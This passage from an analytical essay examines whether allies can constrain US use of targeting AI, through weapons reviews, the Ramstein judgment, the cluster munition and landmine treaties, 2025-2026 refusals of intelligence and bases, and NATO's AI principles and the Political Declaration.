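Allies also need to know which rules apply to whom. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains why legal interoperability involves more than managing legal differences. Each state answers for its own part in an operation under its own obligations, so the same act can be lawful for one participant and unlawful for another. Even states that have signed the same treaties may interpret them differently or accept different amounts of legal risk.

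A government rarely escapes this responsibility by putting its troops under a foreign commander. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Netherlands remained responsible for its soldiers in Iraq even though they worked under a British headquarters. The Dutch government had kept full command, including its own rules on the use of force. Goddard doubts that a state would give up enough control to avoid responsibility. National caveats therefore have a legal purpose as well as a political one.

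NATO expects every participant to act lawfully under the rules that apply to it, and does not try to give its members one body of law. Hill describes this approach as a pragmatic tradition in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, written in 2020 just after he left his post as NATO's legal adviser. He feared that uncertainty about the rules for military AI could erode trust and hamper cooperation. The tradition could hide this problem, though, since each government can honestly certify that it is acting lawfully while they all mean different things by "lawfully".

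Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

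A state's completed weapons review gives its allies limited assurance. The reviewing state tests the weapon against its own legal obligations, which may differ from an ally's, and it has no duty to publish the result or the evidence. If an ally buys the same weapon, it must determine for itself whether the weapon is lawful, but if it only supplies data to a partner's weapon, Article 36 gives it no right to see any part of the review.

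It isn't clear that Article 36 requires a review of every system in the dispute. An autonomous drone that selects and attacks targets is plainly a weapon. Software like Maven only recommends targets, and lawyers disagree about when such software counts as a "means or method of warfare". A state that reviewed a missile but not the software that recommended its target could fairly claim to have complied with Article 36, but an ally worried about the software would learn nothing about it from that claim.

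Software also changes after the review. In a hypothetical case, a partner approves a targeting program in January based on tests in open desert. In April the supplier replaces the underlying model, and in June commanders lower the minimum confidence score for putting a vehicle on the target list. Then the war moves into a city. The missile stays the same throughout, so an ally looking only at the weapon would see no change.

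The ICRC's guide to these reviews calls for a new one when a modification alters how a weapon functions. That rule is workable for a new warhead, but developers can alter a model every few weeks, and many changes will seem too small to review again even if their combined effect is large. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons also called for fresh testing after changes, but the results go to American officials. A review would be more useful to an ally if it came with the version number, the test conditions, the approved settings and a promise to report later changes. Allies could agree to exchange all of this, but Article 36 doesn't require them to.

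### The Ramstein judgment

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike killed five people in the Yemeni village of Khashamer: a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. Operators in the United States flew such drones through Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. The base relayed the signal because the curvature of the Earth prevented a single satellite from carrying it between the United States and the Middle East. US forces had told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that they planned a satellite relay station at Ramstein, and the ministry had replied that it had no objection.

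Two of the cleric's nephews sued the German government in October 2014. A court in Cologne dismissed the case, but in 2019 an appeals court in Münster ordered the government to verify that American drone operations through Ramstein complied with international law. Germany's highest administrative court overturned that order in 2020. The nephews then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that Germany had failed to protect their right to life.

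In its judgment of 15 July 2025, the court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from another state. Frau and Brunner (2026) set out the two conditions in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*. First, the danger must have a sufficient link to German public authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight. Second, there must be a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the humanitarian or human rights law that protects life. There must be weighty indications of this risk, which could include rulings by international courts or reports from human rights organisations.

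The nephews appear to have met the first condition. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a commentary for German law students, the judges thought the relay station seemed enough to give Germany a special responsibility. The station stood on German soil and served the drone missions specifically, and the government had known about it.

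The complaint failed on the second condition. The United States holds that members of an armed group are lawful targets because they belong to it, even when they aren't fighting. The ICRC generally wants evidence that a person is directly taking part in hostilities. The court found the American view tenable without deciding which side was right, and it gave considerable weight to the German government's own legal assessment so long as that was tenable too. It therefore saw no weighty sign of systematic violations.

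Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) summarises the ruling as a finding that Berlin was not violating international law. The court's reasoning was narrower, and the judges did not have to decide whether American assurances about Ramstein would have been enough if Germany had owed a duty. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for reviewing the government's view of international law so lightly.

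The court had a chance to apply its test again when a Palestinian man from Gaza challenged German export licences for parts of Israeli tanks, but in February 2026 it declined to take up the case. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) argues that the court avoided its own test by holding that Germany's export laws already provided general protection and that the man had no standing. Its two authors are not neutral, since they work for the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported him and the Yemeni nephews. But their complaint about the effect of the court's decisions is reasonable, because neither case required the German government to withhold anything.

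For an ally worried about AI, the judgment helps mainly with the first condition, because a data link or server on German soil could tie Germany to a partner's strikes. The second condition would be much harder to meet, because a German court would probably find it at least tenable for a partner to argue that existing law does not require a person to approve every strike. The nephews also waited nearly eleven years for an answer, and a targeting program would go through many versions in that time.

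### Cluster munitions and landmines

Allies have already had to cooperate despite disagreeing about whole classes of weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosives over a wide area, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. More than 100 states have joined, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada, but the United States has not. American use of cluster munitions therefore isn't wrongful, and Article 16 doesn't apply, unless the particular attack breaks some other rule.

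However, the convention's own first article forbids members to help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. Taken literally, this might have stopped a Canadian officer from planning air operations in an American headquarters. Several American allies wanted protection against that, which led to Article 21. It allows members to join military operations with non-member states that might use cluster munitions, but they must tell those states about their own treaty obligations and make their best efforts to discourage use of the weapons. A member still may not use, acquire or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of munition.

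Some members have used this permission broadly. Canada's law lets its officers, when working with a non-member's forces, direct or authorise activities that may involve cluster munitions. Australia's law lets visiting forces from non-member states keep the weapons at Australian bases and carry them through the country. Other members insist that the treaty forbids foreign stockpiles and transit, since Article 21 refers only to cooperation and operations.

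After the treaty was adopted, Norway talked to Washington about the American cluster munitions on its territory and offered to destroy them along with its own. The United States removed them in 2010. Britain also asked the United States to remove its stocks, and later announced that no foreign cluster munitions remained on British territory. But a leaked American cable from 2009 records British and American officials discussing "temporary exceptions" for particular operations, and a British official suggesting that they settle the matter after Parliament had finished with the treaty.

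Landmines caused a similar split. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has no equivalent of Article 21, but Britain, Canada and others declared that merely joining operations with a non-member would not break it. The United States removed its antipersonnel mines from Norway, Italy and Spain, while Germany and Japan considered American mines at bases on their soil to be outside their jurisdiction.

The clearest limit that treaty members placed on non-members was therefore on the weapons non-members kept on members' territory. Moving a stockpile matters, but the weapon remains available elsewhere. There is also some evidence of a wider effect. The United States hardly used cluster munitions itself for about two decades after invading Iraq in 2003, and it laid almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Public stigma, which the treaties helped to create, may well have contributed.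 So may the weapons' high failure rates and the kinds of war the United States was fighting, and these causes are difficult to separate from pressure by allies.

The effect was weak when the military need seemed great. In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapons, but none stopped working with the United States or Ukraine. Germany's president said that his country should not block the United States. In 2024 German broadcasters reported that American cluster shells for Ukraine had come through a US Army depot in Germany.

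Some allies then dropped the limits. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus and their forces' need for more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland gave similar reasons. Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties.

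The withdrawing governments gave Russia as their reason, and Article 21 already let Lithuania operate alongside American forces without leaving the treaty. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence about *G*, the military gain from removing a constraint, than for the rival hypothesis that strict states move towards their permissive partner. When governments came to think that *G* was large, they left a treaty they had ratified, and a non-binding promise about AI would presumably be easier to abandon.

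### When an AI system could trigger these duties

No treaty in force requires a person to approve every strike, so an ally cannot be helping its partner break such a rule. The ally would have a legal reason to withhold help only if the missing constraint led the partner to violate older rules. For example, the partner might attack people by relying on a program that could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, without anyone taking feasible steps to check. The ally would have to know about this, or at least see the pattern that the ICRC describes, and its footage or airbase would have to contribute significantly to the unlawful strikes. In a German court, the government's defence of its partner's conduct would also have to be untenable.

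Even then, the duty would give a partner reason to constrain its AI only if the violations came from missing checks and would fall once those checks were restored. If strikes were unlawful because commanders ordered attacks on civilians, adding a human approval step would change little, and a careful ally would have to refuse help either way.

States could create a more direct duty to withhold help through a treaty that bans particular autonomous weapons and forbids members to assist in their use, as the cluster munitions treaty does for those weapons. Governments that depend on American forces would very likely ask for an exception like that treaty's Article 21, and the details of the exception would determine how much help members had to withhold.

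An ally can refuse to help before the law compels it to. Moynihan advises governments to assess the risks before they help, attach conditions, and monitor what happens. The drone country could share its footage on condition that an officer independently confirms each target and that the partner reports any change to the software. If the partner refused those terms, the drone country would have a sensible legal reason to withhold the footage.

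## Intelligence and bases withheld from the United States in 2025 and 2026

Several allies withheld help from the United States in 2025 and 2026, so the second half of premise 2 is at least sometimes true. Britain, Canada and Colombia restricted intelligence sharing because of American strikes on suspected drug boats, although the British decision is known only from unnamed sources. Spain and Britain then refused bases for the war on Iran. None of these governments publicly cited AI as a reason, and the refusals seem to have changed American conduct very little.

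### The strikes on suspected drug boats

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. Until then, allies had helped to find such boats, and the US Coast Guard had stopped them, seized the drugs and detained the crews. Britain, which keeps intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, usually sent what it learned to Joint Interagency Task Force South, a headquarters in Florida where several partner nations have representatives.

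Soon after the first strikes, British officials began to worry that the United States would use their information to choose targets. Britain stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats, according to the CNN report *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). Its sources said that Britain considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. When the report appeared on 11 November, the strikes had killed 76 people, some of them after the pause began more than a month earlier.

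Canada chose a narrower restriction. Its forces had helped the US Coast Guard in the region for nearly two decades and planned to continue, but CNN's sources said Canada had told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for lethal strikes. In public, a defence spokesperson said only that Canada's work with the Coast Guard was "separate and distinct" from the strikes.

Canada's approach lets it continue the cooperation it approves of, but relies on the Americans to keep the two uses apart, which may be difficult even if they try. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Australia and New Zealand whose members share signals and geospatial intelligence by default. Human Rights Watch's *US*, a December 2025 statement on the strikes, quotes a description of one Five Eyes country's product as often "indistinguishable" from another's. It also cites research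 suggesting that the United States was probably using a Canadian-made camera system in the strikes. A condition on intelligence would not have affected equipment that Canada had already let the Americans buy.

Colombia acted the most openly. On the day of the CNN report, President Gustavo Petro ordered all levels of law-enforcement intelligence to suspend dealings with American security agencies for as long as the missile attacks on boats continued. A day later he offered to keep cooperating if he had a guarantee that nobody would use Colombian intelligence to violate human rights. This offer was much milder than his original order, and its condition was close to Canada's.

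The heads of the two main Dutch intelligence services had already said in October that their services were sharing less intelligence with the United States, including on Russia. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) quote the head of military intelligence as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." The head of the domestic service mentioned human rights violations and the politicisation of intelligence. Both were describing the relationship in general and did not tie the change to the boat strikes.

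Of these decisions, the Dutch one comes closest to supporting the AI argument, because a service with general doubts about how a partner uses information could easily extend them to the partner's software. But the partner can't tell from general doubts what it would have to change. Petro, by contrast, named a condition, which was that the strikes stop.

The head of France's anti-drug office said that no European country would pass on operational intelligence that might help justify a strike on a ship, but added that the question had not come up.

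### Washington's response

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the reports about Britain a "fake story". When reporters asked Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, she declined to discuss intelligence and pointed out that Rubio had dismissed some of the reports, which was not quite a denial. The CNN account is specific and fits what Britain's lawyers would probably advise, but neither government has confirmed it. Their silence suited both of them, because Britain could avoid complicity without a public quarrel and the United States did not have to explain why its closest intelligence partner thought it was breaking the law.

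It's hard to tell how much damage the restrictions did. The senior Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee evidently did not know, since on 20 November they asked the director of national intelligence whether the reports were accurate, how much damage she expected and what she would do to limit it. Anita Anand, Canada's foreign minister, said the United States had made clear that it was using its own intelligence for the strikes. If that is true, losing allied intelligence did little to hinder the strikes, and *V* in the earlier inequality was close to zero. It would mainly have hindered the Coast Guard's searches and arrests, to which no ally objected.

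The strikes continued. Human Rights Watch had counted 23 strikes and 87 deaths by early December 2025. A strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the United States had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), and another followed on 5 December. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) puts the total at 248 deaths or more. Over two thirds of those deaths came after CNN reported the British halt.

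The pace did slow, from more than 1.5 strikes a week in the first three months to about one a week over the following year. The strike on 30 November was the first the United States had disclosed in more than a month. Pressure from allies could have contributed to the slowdown, as could a change in how traffickers move drugs or doubts inside the American military. CNN reported that Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded US forces in the region, had offered to resign in October 2025 after questioning whether the strikes were legal. There is no evidence that the United States held back to regain access to its allies' intelligence.

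### Spain closes its bases and airspace

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Spain refused to let American aircraft use Rota and Morón, two bases in southern Spain that it shares with the United States under a bilateral agreement. El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026) reports that by 30 March Spain had also closed its airspace to American military flights taking part in the war, including those by aircraft stationed elsewhere in Europe.

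Spain's reason was the legality of the war. In June its defence minister, Margarita Robles, replied to the United States that Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law, and called Spain a "responsible and committed" ally, according to ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026). Unlike Britain over the boats, Spain defended its decision publicly while the fighting and the American complaints continued.

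Spain withheld more than any other ally discussed here, but the United States could work around it. It had started the war without Spanish bases, and in March its bombers began flying from Fairford in England. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) counts 18 B-1 and B-52 bombers arriving there between 6 and 13 March. Justice in Conflict's *It is not too late to change course* (2026) reports that other European countries also let American forces use their facilities. American commanders had worked around refusals in Kosovo in much the same way.

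Closing the airspace had a wider effect than closing the bases, because it applied even to aircraft that another ally had agreed to host. Those aircraft could still fly around Spain, but this probably took more time and fuel.

Refusals by Gulf states did not prevent the war either. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) reports that Gulf states hosting American bases insisted they had not let anyone attack Iran from those bases, and that several had tried to talk Washington out of the operation. The attack went ahead, and Iran struck many of those states anyway.

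*U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that by August the United States was expanding Morón to hold more B-52s. Spain had just refused to let the United States use the base for bomber missions against Iran. Washington may value the base enough to accept Spain's right to refuse, or it may expect a different answer next time. The project may also reveal little about Washington's reaction to the refusal, since military construction takes a long time to plan. In any case, a larger American presence at Morón would give Spain more to withhold in a future war.

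### What Britain refused and later allowed

Britain's position changed several times in 2026:

| Date | American use of British bases against Iran |
|---|---|
| February | Britain reportedly refuses |
| 1 March | Britain allows strikes on missile depots and launchers used against its regional allies |
| 20 March | Britain adds missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| 21 July | A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly approves "defensive" strikes again |

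Evidence of the February refusal comes mainly from the press. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Britain had blocked the use of bases such as Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, because an attack on Iran could violate international law. On 1 March Starmer (2026), then prime minister, said in *PM statement on Iran* that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes, partly because it preferred a negotiated settlement. He told Parliament the next day, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), that President Trump disagreed with this decision. Carns (2026), a junior defence minister, wrote in *RAF Fairford* that British bases had played no part in the initial strikes and that permission depends on the nature and purpose of an operation. Neither Starmer nor Carns quite says in these statements that Washington asked for the bases and Britain refused, but Chatham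 House treats the refusal as a fact.

The statements are clearer about what Britain allowed. UK Government (2026), a summary of its legal position, permits "specific and limited defensive action" against Iranian missile facilities involved in attacks on regional allies. The legal basis was collective self-defence, which lets a state help another that is under armed attack and has asked for help, as Britain's allies in the Gulf had. Starmer promised to keep the decision under review and said Britain would not join offensive American strikes.

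Read strictly, these terms would let an aircraft from Fairford destroy a launcher that had fired at Qatar, but not one that threatened only Israel or American troops. Chatham House doubted that anyone could apply this distinction in the middle of a war, since Iran had presumably used some of the same sites against all three. It also thought that American pilots might find it hard to accept a rule that stopped them from attacking weapons aimed at their own forces.

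On 1 March, Starmer attributed the change to Iran's retaliation. Iran had fired on countries that had not attacked it, and at least 200,000 British citizens were in the region. Chatham House adds that the arrangement was presumably also meant to soothe Trump's anger at the earlier refusal. If so, it partly fits the rival hypothesis that a cautious ally loosens its limits to stay on good terms with a more aggressive one. But the retaliation came the same weekend and gave Britain its own reason to change, so the two motives are hard to separate.

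Britain later loosened these limits. On 20 March it extended its permission to cover sites that threatened shipping, according to House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Iran and the United States reached a conditional ceasefire on 8 April, but the fighting later resumed, and in July Trump again wanted to use British bases. By then he had threatened Iran's civilian infrastructure, according to South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026). Burnham agreed just after taking office, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*, which cites a Bloomberg report. His office made no official statement.

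Britain's conditions could have shaped what the bombers at Fairford attacked, but they did not apply to American aircraft flying from elsewhere. Drone Wars UK argues that hosting the bombers freed other bases and equipment for the offensive campaign. Britain may therefore have kept its territory from being used for strikes it considered unlawful while doing little to restrain the war as a whole. The February refusal probably made the American attack slower and less convenient, since Fairford is much closer to Iran than the bombers' bases in North America, but the United States attacked without using the base.

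### Whether Britain could check the targets

In 1999 Britain had to approve the targets of every American aircraft flying from its soil. It is not clear whether Britain had that power in 2026. On 2 March a questioner asked the foreign secretary whether Britain would approve targets, monitor each strike and suspend access if a strike hit something other than a missile site. She answered that "longstanding operational arrangements for partners and allies" would apply.

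The defence ministry's written answers were no more informative. When an MP asked whether Britain could approve or refuse individual targets, Carns repeated the agreed purpose of the strikes and cited operational security. Carns gave a similar reply in April when asked whether the ministry monitored the results, including civilian casualties. When asked in May whether the defence secretary reviewed target-level information before approving missions, Carns replied that Britain considers the legal basis and policy rationale of all its operational support. That could describe one general decision in March or a check before every flight.

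Drone Wars UK thinks a British veto over individual missions is unlikely. It describes the bombers as part of an American chain of command that runs from an operations centre thousands of miles away, and suggests that some crews may not have received a target until after take-off. This happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when bombers from Fairford joined a pool of aircraft over the country and controllers called them in as targets appeared. A veto designed for a list of fixed targets would be of little use if a target was chosen twenty minutes before the strike.

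Outsiders could see very little. Almost all the bombers flew without appearing on public flight trackers, and screens at the base hid the weapons crews were loading. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the use of Fairford for the war, bases much of its case on what is possible or probable. The government may also have had a veto that worked well and kept silent about it. But in public, Britain relied on American assurances that each strike stayed within the agreed limits.

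To enforce its published terms, Britain needed to know which site each aircraft bombed and what Iran had been using it for. A rule about AI would have been even harder to enforce, because Britain would also have had to know how the site got onto the target list.

### Who objected to the AI

Allies had reason to ask about AI in this war because the United States was openly using it for targeting. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly killing 168 civilians, including schoolchildren. In a letter to Britain's attorney general on 23 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the attack to outdated targeting data.

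Human Rights Watch said that the attack raised questions about the role of AI in choosing targets. The reported cause doesn't show what role, if any, AI played, because either a program that ranked targets or a human analyst could have put the school on a list by using the same old database. Requiring an officer to approve the strike would have helped only if the officer had newer information or the time to look for it. As far as Human Rights Watch knew, the attack did not involve a British base.

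Drone Wars UK argued that the speed of AI targeting makes weak rules of engagement, poor intelligence and thin human oversight more dangerous. Amnesty International UK's *UK government has serious questions to answer over US using British bases* asked what Britain could guarantee about American weapons and targeting systems. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) warned about relying too heavily on AI-supported targeting and called for common rules on how people and these systems work together.

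These were campaigners and researchers. Starmer's two statements and the British legal summary do not mention AI or human control, and the published conditions concern only which sites the Americans could attack and for what purpose. Robles based Spain's refusal on international law. CNN's sources said that Britain objected to the killings themselves in the attacks on boats. Petro's order would have ended when the missile attacks did.

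Britain was also unlikely to object to AI in targeting as such. On 4 February, less than four weeks before the war began, defence minister Pollard (2026) told an MP, in *Defence*, that AI could improve the speed, accuracy and consistency of several stages of the targeting process.

The boat strikes are especially weak evidence about human control, because a senior official seems to have made the campaign's most notorious decision. The Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had ordered a second strike on the survivors of an attack on 2 September 2025. Hegseth denied giving the order and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had correctly decided to sink the boat. An ally that considered the killings illegal would have had the same objection if no computer had been involved.

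Spain's refusal has the same problem as evidence for the AI argument. Spain objected to the war itself, which makes *p* and *q* equal, so the United States could not have reopened Rota or Morón by adding a human approval step. Spain may still dislike American AI without having said so. A government that already has a strong legal reason to refuse doesn't need to give a second one, particularly one that depends on classified details of how an ally chooses its targets.

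The allies acted on easily available facts. Hegseth posted videos showing boats in the moments before missiles struck them, and the United States announced its attack on Iran. An ally worried that officers approved software recommendations too quickly would need evidence from the United States, which had little reason to provide it. The allies' silence about AI could therefore reflect ignorance, indifference or both.

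Britain's permission in March is the best test among these cases. Britain considered the strikes it was supporting lawful, so it no longer had an overriding reason to refuse, and it could set terms because the United States had asked for the bases. The published conditions do not require independent confirmation of each target or notice of changes to the targeting software, though the full agreement could. The limit on targets would also restrain AI indirectly, because a bomber from Fairford was not supposed to attack a power station even if a program ranked it highly. Since Britain's own defence ministry wanted more AI in targeting, ministers probably cared a good deal about what the Americans bombed but let them decide how to choose the targets.

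## Shared principles for military AI and the national rules beneath them

To attach a condition about targeting software to the use of its bases in March 2026, Britain would have needed a standard to cite. NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021, and nearly 60 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, an American text with much of the same content. An ally could cite either one to object to an untested system or one that nobody could switch off. But neither specifies how much a person has to do before a strike, so premise 3 holds only in extreme cases. In 2026 the United States also began rewriting its own rules, with little visible involvement from its allies.

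### NATO's six principles

NATO published its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. Members committed to following the principles throughout the life of any AI application they develop or consider deploying. The principles cover all types of AI, including autonomous weapons and the software that ranked the missile launcher in the hypothetical strike. The right-hand column below gives one interpretation of what they would mean for that software.

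| Principle | What members agreed to do | What it could mean for the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law | A legal adviser can explain how officers may lawfully use the rankings |
| Responsibility and accountability | Apply appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | A particular officer answers for the strike |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems "appropriately understandable" and open to review | Analysts can find out which data put the launcher near the top |
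| Reliability | Define each system's uses and test it for them throughout its life | Testers tried it on similar targets, and again after each update |
| Governability | Provide suitable human-machine interaction and a way to deactivate the system | An operator can override it or turn it off |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data | Developers check whether it mistakes lorries for launchers more often in some places |

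Responsibility and governability bear most directly on human control. Explainability matters too, because an officer who can't see why the software ranked a target highly can't easily question the ranking. But none of the six principles requires a person to approve a strike. Responsibility and governability could both be satisfied even if an officer clicked through fifty recommendations in five minutes, as long as the officer was clearly responsible for all fifty and the software could be reliably switched off.

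Much of NATO's wording comes from the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which already included "appropriate levels of judgment and care", well-defined uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO made lawfulness a separate principle and otherwise stayed close to the American text. In 2021, the allies therefore adopted a standard the United States already had, rather than drawing it towards a stricter one. This gives the rival hypothesis some support, although the United States, which set the terms, was then ahead of its allies in writing down safeguards.

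NATO linked the principles to interoperability from the start, describing them as a baseline aimed at "providing coherence for both NATO and Allies to enable interoperability". Its strategy doesn't explain how this would work. The principles would most likely help by building trust, because an ally will be more willing to act on a program's output if it believes its partner tested the program properly.

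The same strategy does not change members' existing national and international commitments, so a country that bans its forces from using autonomous weapons and one that allows them can both support all six principles without contradiction.

### NATO's review board and later plans

NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into working rules. Each member country nominates one person to the board. Its most important task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. When the board first met, in February 2023, it planned to finish the standard by the end of that year.

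NATO planned a process standard, which assesses how a team develops a system but doesn't set a score the system must reach, so even a finished certificate would give an ally less assurance than the word suggests. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects would periodically assess themselves against the principles. National governments may use the board's tools, but only NATO's own commands and agencies have to comply with the standard once it exists. The version of Maven that NATO bought would presumably come under these rules. The version that American forces used against Iran would not, unless Washington volunteered it. NATO also told the board to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

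In its 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan, NATO extended the principles to autonomous systems that use AI and promised to align with the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in 2019. The CCW is a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and it is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its guiding principles confirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons but set no threshold for human approval either.

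The plan's goals indicate how much the allies had yet to agree on. One was a shared understanding of what an autonomous system is. Another was to deploy interoperable systems together while managing "different levels of autonomy", which assumes that the levels will stay different.

After generative AI had spread quickly, NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept the six principles. The goals now included more standards and assessment templates, the key parts of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, and growing interoperability between all members' AI systems. NATO acknowledged that it needed to learn more about which testers and certification bodies were available. The public text does not indicate that the board had finished its certification standard, which was by then at least six months late.

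NATO has created a set of principles, a board to discuss them and a network of affiliated test centres. Common testing and certification were still goals in its 2024 strategy.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November, after consulting other governments. Most of the revised text's ten measures resemble NATO's principles. Those measures include legal reviews, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, steps against bias and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

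Some of the measures are more specific than NATO's. Senior officials should oversee AI with high-consequence uses, such as weapons. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its users should check that its safety features haven't degraded. States should also train the people who use or approve these systems to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The training measure comes closest to addressing the problem of the officer who clicks through recommendations, but it covers only what the officer knows and doesn't specify how long a review should take.

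A state's systems should also be transparent to, and auditable by, "their relevant defense personnel", which means the state's own personnel. This gives allies no right to inspect the systems.

The first version asked states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this. The closest provision in the revised version for other weapons is that states should use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and control. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon and never sees its targets could still be part of such a chain.

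The declaration is not legally binding, and it has no inspectors or complaints procedure. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in the United States in March 2024 to discuss putting the measures into practice.

There is little sign that the United States still promotes the declaration. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which does not mention the declaration. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement, so an ally could still cite the ten measures to the US government, which wrote them, but that government no longer seems to consider the declaration important.

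### Summits and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea have led a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, held in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024. Kliman thinks Washington has moved away from that blueprint.

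At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed, but the United States and China declined. The text was mild, affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI, encouraging clear chains of command, and asking states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. American forces could probably have met all of this without changing how they fight, so the United States may have objected more to joining international rules than to any particular limit.

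American votes at the United Nations moved in the same direction. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In late 2025 it voted against the next one, as did Russia and North Korea. More than 150 states, including most of NATO, voted in favour.

In September 2026 the United States went beyond voting no when American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards from a text on lethal autonomous weapons on the last day of CCW negotiations in Geneva, according to a Washington Post investigation. Tan (2026) relayed the investigation in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The diplomats removed requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics when using AI weapons, and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the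 two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

Xinhua has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but the South Korean broadcaster SBS carried the same findings in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). The original report relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen. The Geneva text is not binding but could become the basis for a treaty.

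The United States had accepted reliability as one of NATO's six principles, and Trump's own memorandum requires reliable AI. The United States therefore seems to object to an international text under which others could call its weapons unreliable, rather than to reliable weapons, which it evidently accepts. By contrast, no NATO principle requires people to review targets. The clause requiring this review would have given allies, at least on paper, the kind of standard premise 3 needs, but it is among those the United States helped to delete.

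### Human judgment and human control

The American standard for human control comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. According to a letter from the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the weapons must also work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an adversary.

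Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

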